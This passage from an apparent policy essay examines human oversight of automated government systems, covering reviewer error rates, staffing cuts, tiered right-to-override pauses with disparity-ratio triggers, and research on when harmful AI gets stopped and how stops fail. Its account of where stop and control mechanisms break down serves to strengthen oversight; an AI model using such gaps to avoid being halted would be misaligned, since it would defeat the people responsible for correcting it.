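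One reply is that reviewers fail because agencies give them too little training, authority and time, which agencies can change. Article 26 of the EU AI Act takes this approach by requiring that reviewers have competence, training, authority and support. Some evidence supports this view. Allegheny's screeners rejected false labels more often than correct ones, and in Michigan a smaller share of fraud findings proved wrong when an investigator took part.

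Both results also support Green, because the screeners still followed most of the false labels and many of the findings that involved an investigator were still wrong. It is unsafe for lawmakers to simply assume that people can oversee algorithms, although these cases do not establish that they cannot.

Reviewers can also introduce errors. Suppose a system gets 50 of 1,000 cases wrong, and a reviewer who examines all of them catches 70% of the errors but also changes 3% of the correct results. This leaves 15 of the original errors and adds about 29 new ones, so 1,000 reviews reduce the number of wrong decisions only from 50 to about 44. If training raises detection to 80% and cuts wrong changes to 1%, the total falls to about 20. Most of that improvement comes from reviewers leaving correct results alone, so an agency that trains its staff only to be suspicious could end up with more wrong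 decisions.

Time is harder to provide than training. In October 2026 an IT official at the US Department of Agriculture said cuts made keeping a human in the loop "untenable" (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts*). GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found skills gaps at the IRS. According to FedScoop, an IRS official told GAO that the agency might shelve a model that flags tax returns because "the program may no longer have staff to conduct the audits".

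The reply to Green therefore works only while an agency keeps paying for reviewers, and agencies often automate to save on staff. Green's demand for evidence would help, because an agency would have to show how many cases its staff can review. It could repeat the test every year and cut the system's caseload if the number of reviewers fell.

### Four hours, 72 hours and 30 days

Another approach is to give people outside the agency the power to stop a system for a limited time. Mushkani (2025), in *Right-to-Override for Critical Urban Control Systems*, proposes this for city software that controls electricity, heating and traffic signals:

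| Who can act | Maximum pause | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Duty engineer | 4 hours | Immediate risk to safety or to the system |
| Designated municipal official | 72 hours | A measure of fairness, accessibility or service quality crosses an agreed limit |
| Civic board with community members | 30 days | Serious, persistent or systemic harm |

During each pause, a fallback that engineers have tested in advance takes over. One trigger for a pause is a disparity ratio, which divides one group's rate of harm, relative to its size or demand, by the rate among everyone else. The suggested limit is 1.2, so officials could act once a group's rate is 20% higher than everyone else's.

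Mushkani tested the idea in simulations with synthetic data. In a simulated power shortage, the ordinary software cut supply to customers with medical or accessibility needs at 5.61 times the rate for others. The fallback reduced this ratio to 0.69 without changing the total electricity cut. In the traffic simulation, the median pedestrian wait fell from 90.4 to 55.9 seconds, while the average vehicle delay rose by six seconds.

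These results show that the trade-offs could be modest, but part of the improvement follows from the design. The power fallback caps disparity when it shares out cuts, so it will produce a low ratio whenever it runs. The simulations can't show whether a tired engineer would press the button or a mayor would accept the board's decision.

The trigger could be useful for benefits. First Nations people made up 16% of those using Australia's employment service providers but 46% of those whose payments the software unlawfully cancelled. Their cancellation rate was therefore about 4.5 times that of other users, (46 ÷ 16) ÷ (54 ÷ 84), which is far above 1.2. Officials could have calculated this ratio without knowing that the cancellations were unlawful.

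A limit of 1.2 would cause many false alarms in such a small group, though. With about 37 cancellations a month, chance alone would have pushed the monthly ratio above 1.2 in almost four months out of ten, even if First Nations people had faced the same risk as everyone else. An agency could measure the ratio over a longer period or set a higher limit, but either would delay a justified pause.

The time limits prevent one official from switching off a public service indefinitely, and they suit traffic signals, where an engineer can restore a fixed plan in minutes. They suit benefits less well because corrections can take much longer. Some of Australia's cancellations are still paused after more than two years, and the invented Medicaid correction took almost seven months. After a 30-day hold, a benefits agency might have to restart software it knew was faulty. A better rule for casework would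 let the board renew the hold until the agency showed that its correction worked.

### Rules for stopping and restarting

Perez argues that a stop button needs its own law to decide who may press it and on what evidence. In February 2026 a man became trapped at the bottom of an escalator in a Massachusetts station. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked stop button, although anyone was allowed to, and he died ten days later. Australian officers likewise did not try to use their new discretion over payments.

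Perez studied how often anyone stops harmful AI by having two language models from different laboratories classify about 1,400 incidents under rules fixed in advance. About 80% of the 1,213 incidents he kept involved no stop. Where a stop had been possible, the missing element was mostly legal or institutional for informational, economic and societal harms. It was mostly technical for physical harms and for AI agents, which carry out a series of steps on their own.

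The 80% figure is not a failure rate, because some incidents are over before anyone could intervene, and a list of harmful incidents probably omits cases in which an early stop prevented the harm. The two models could also have made the same mistakes. Still, the finding about economic harm fits the cases in Australia and Michigan, where agencies quickly switched off the automated decisions once someone in charge gave the order.

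Perez also surveyed 40 AI governance instruments in the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam. Only seven contained binding requirements about stopping, and none fully covered how to coordinate a stop, what evidence to preserve and when a system may restart. He proposes a duty to maintain the ability to stop an AI agent at every point where someone could halt it, emergency powers to order a stop, and a way for regulators and independent evaluators to get the evidence they need. He also wants safeguards for when a stop fails.

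Even a narrow order can stop a whole service if the operator can't identify the people or cases the order covers. In June 2026 the US government ordered the AI company Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from using two of its models. Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew the models from everyone, and restored full access on 1 July after adding a safeguard. States that couldn't identify the households affected by Medicaid's renewal error faced a similar problem.

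Perez's survey and incident data are good evidence that the law has gaps, but they don't test whether his remedies would work. The benefits software cases give some support to rules on restarting systems. Australia's employment department set its own condition for resuming penalties and also judges whether it has met that condition. A statute could require an independent test before penalties resume.

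AI agents would make such rules harder to apply. An agent that handles a benefit claim might request records, write to the claimant and change a payment, so stopping it partway could leave its earlier actions in effect. TIGTA's and GAO's findings concern tax models, staffing and inventories, not agents handling benefits or other casework, so they do not show whether an agency could stop such an agent in time or reverse what it had already done.
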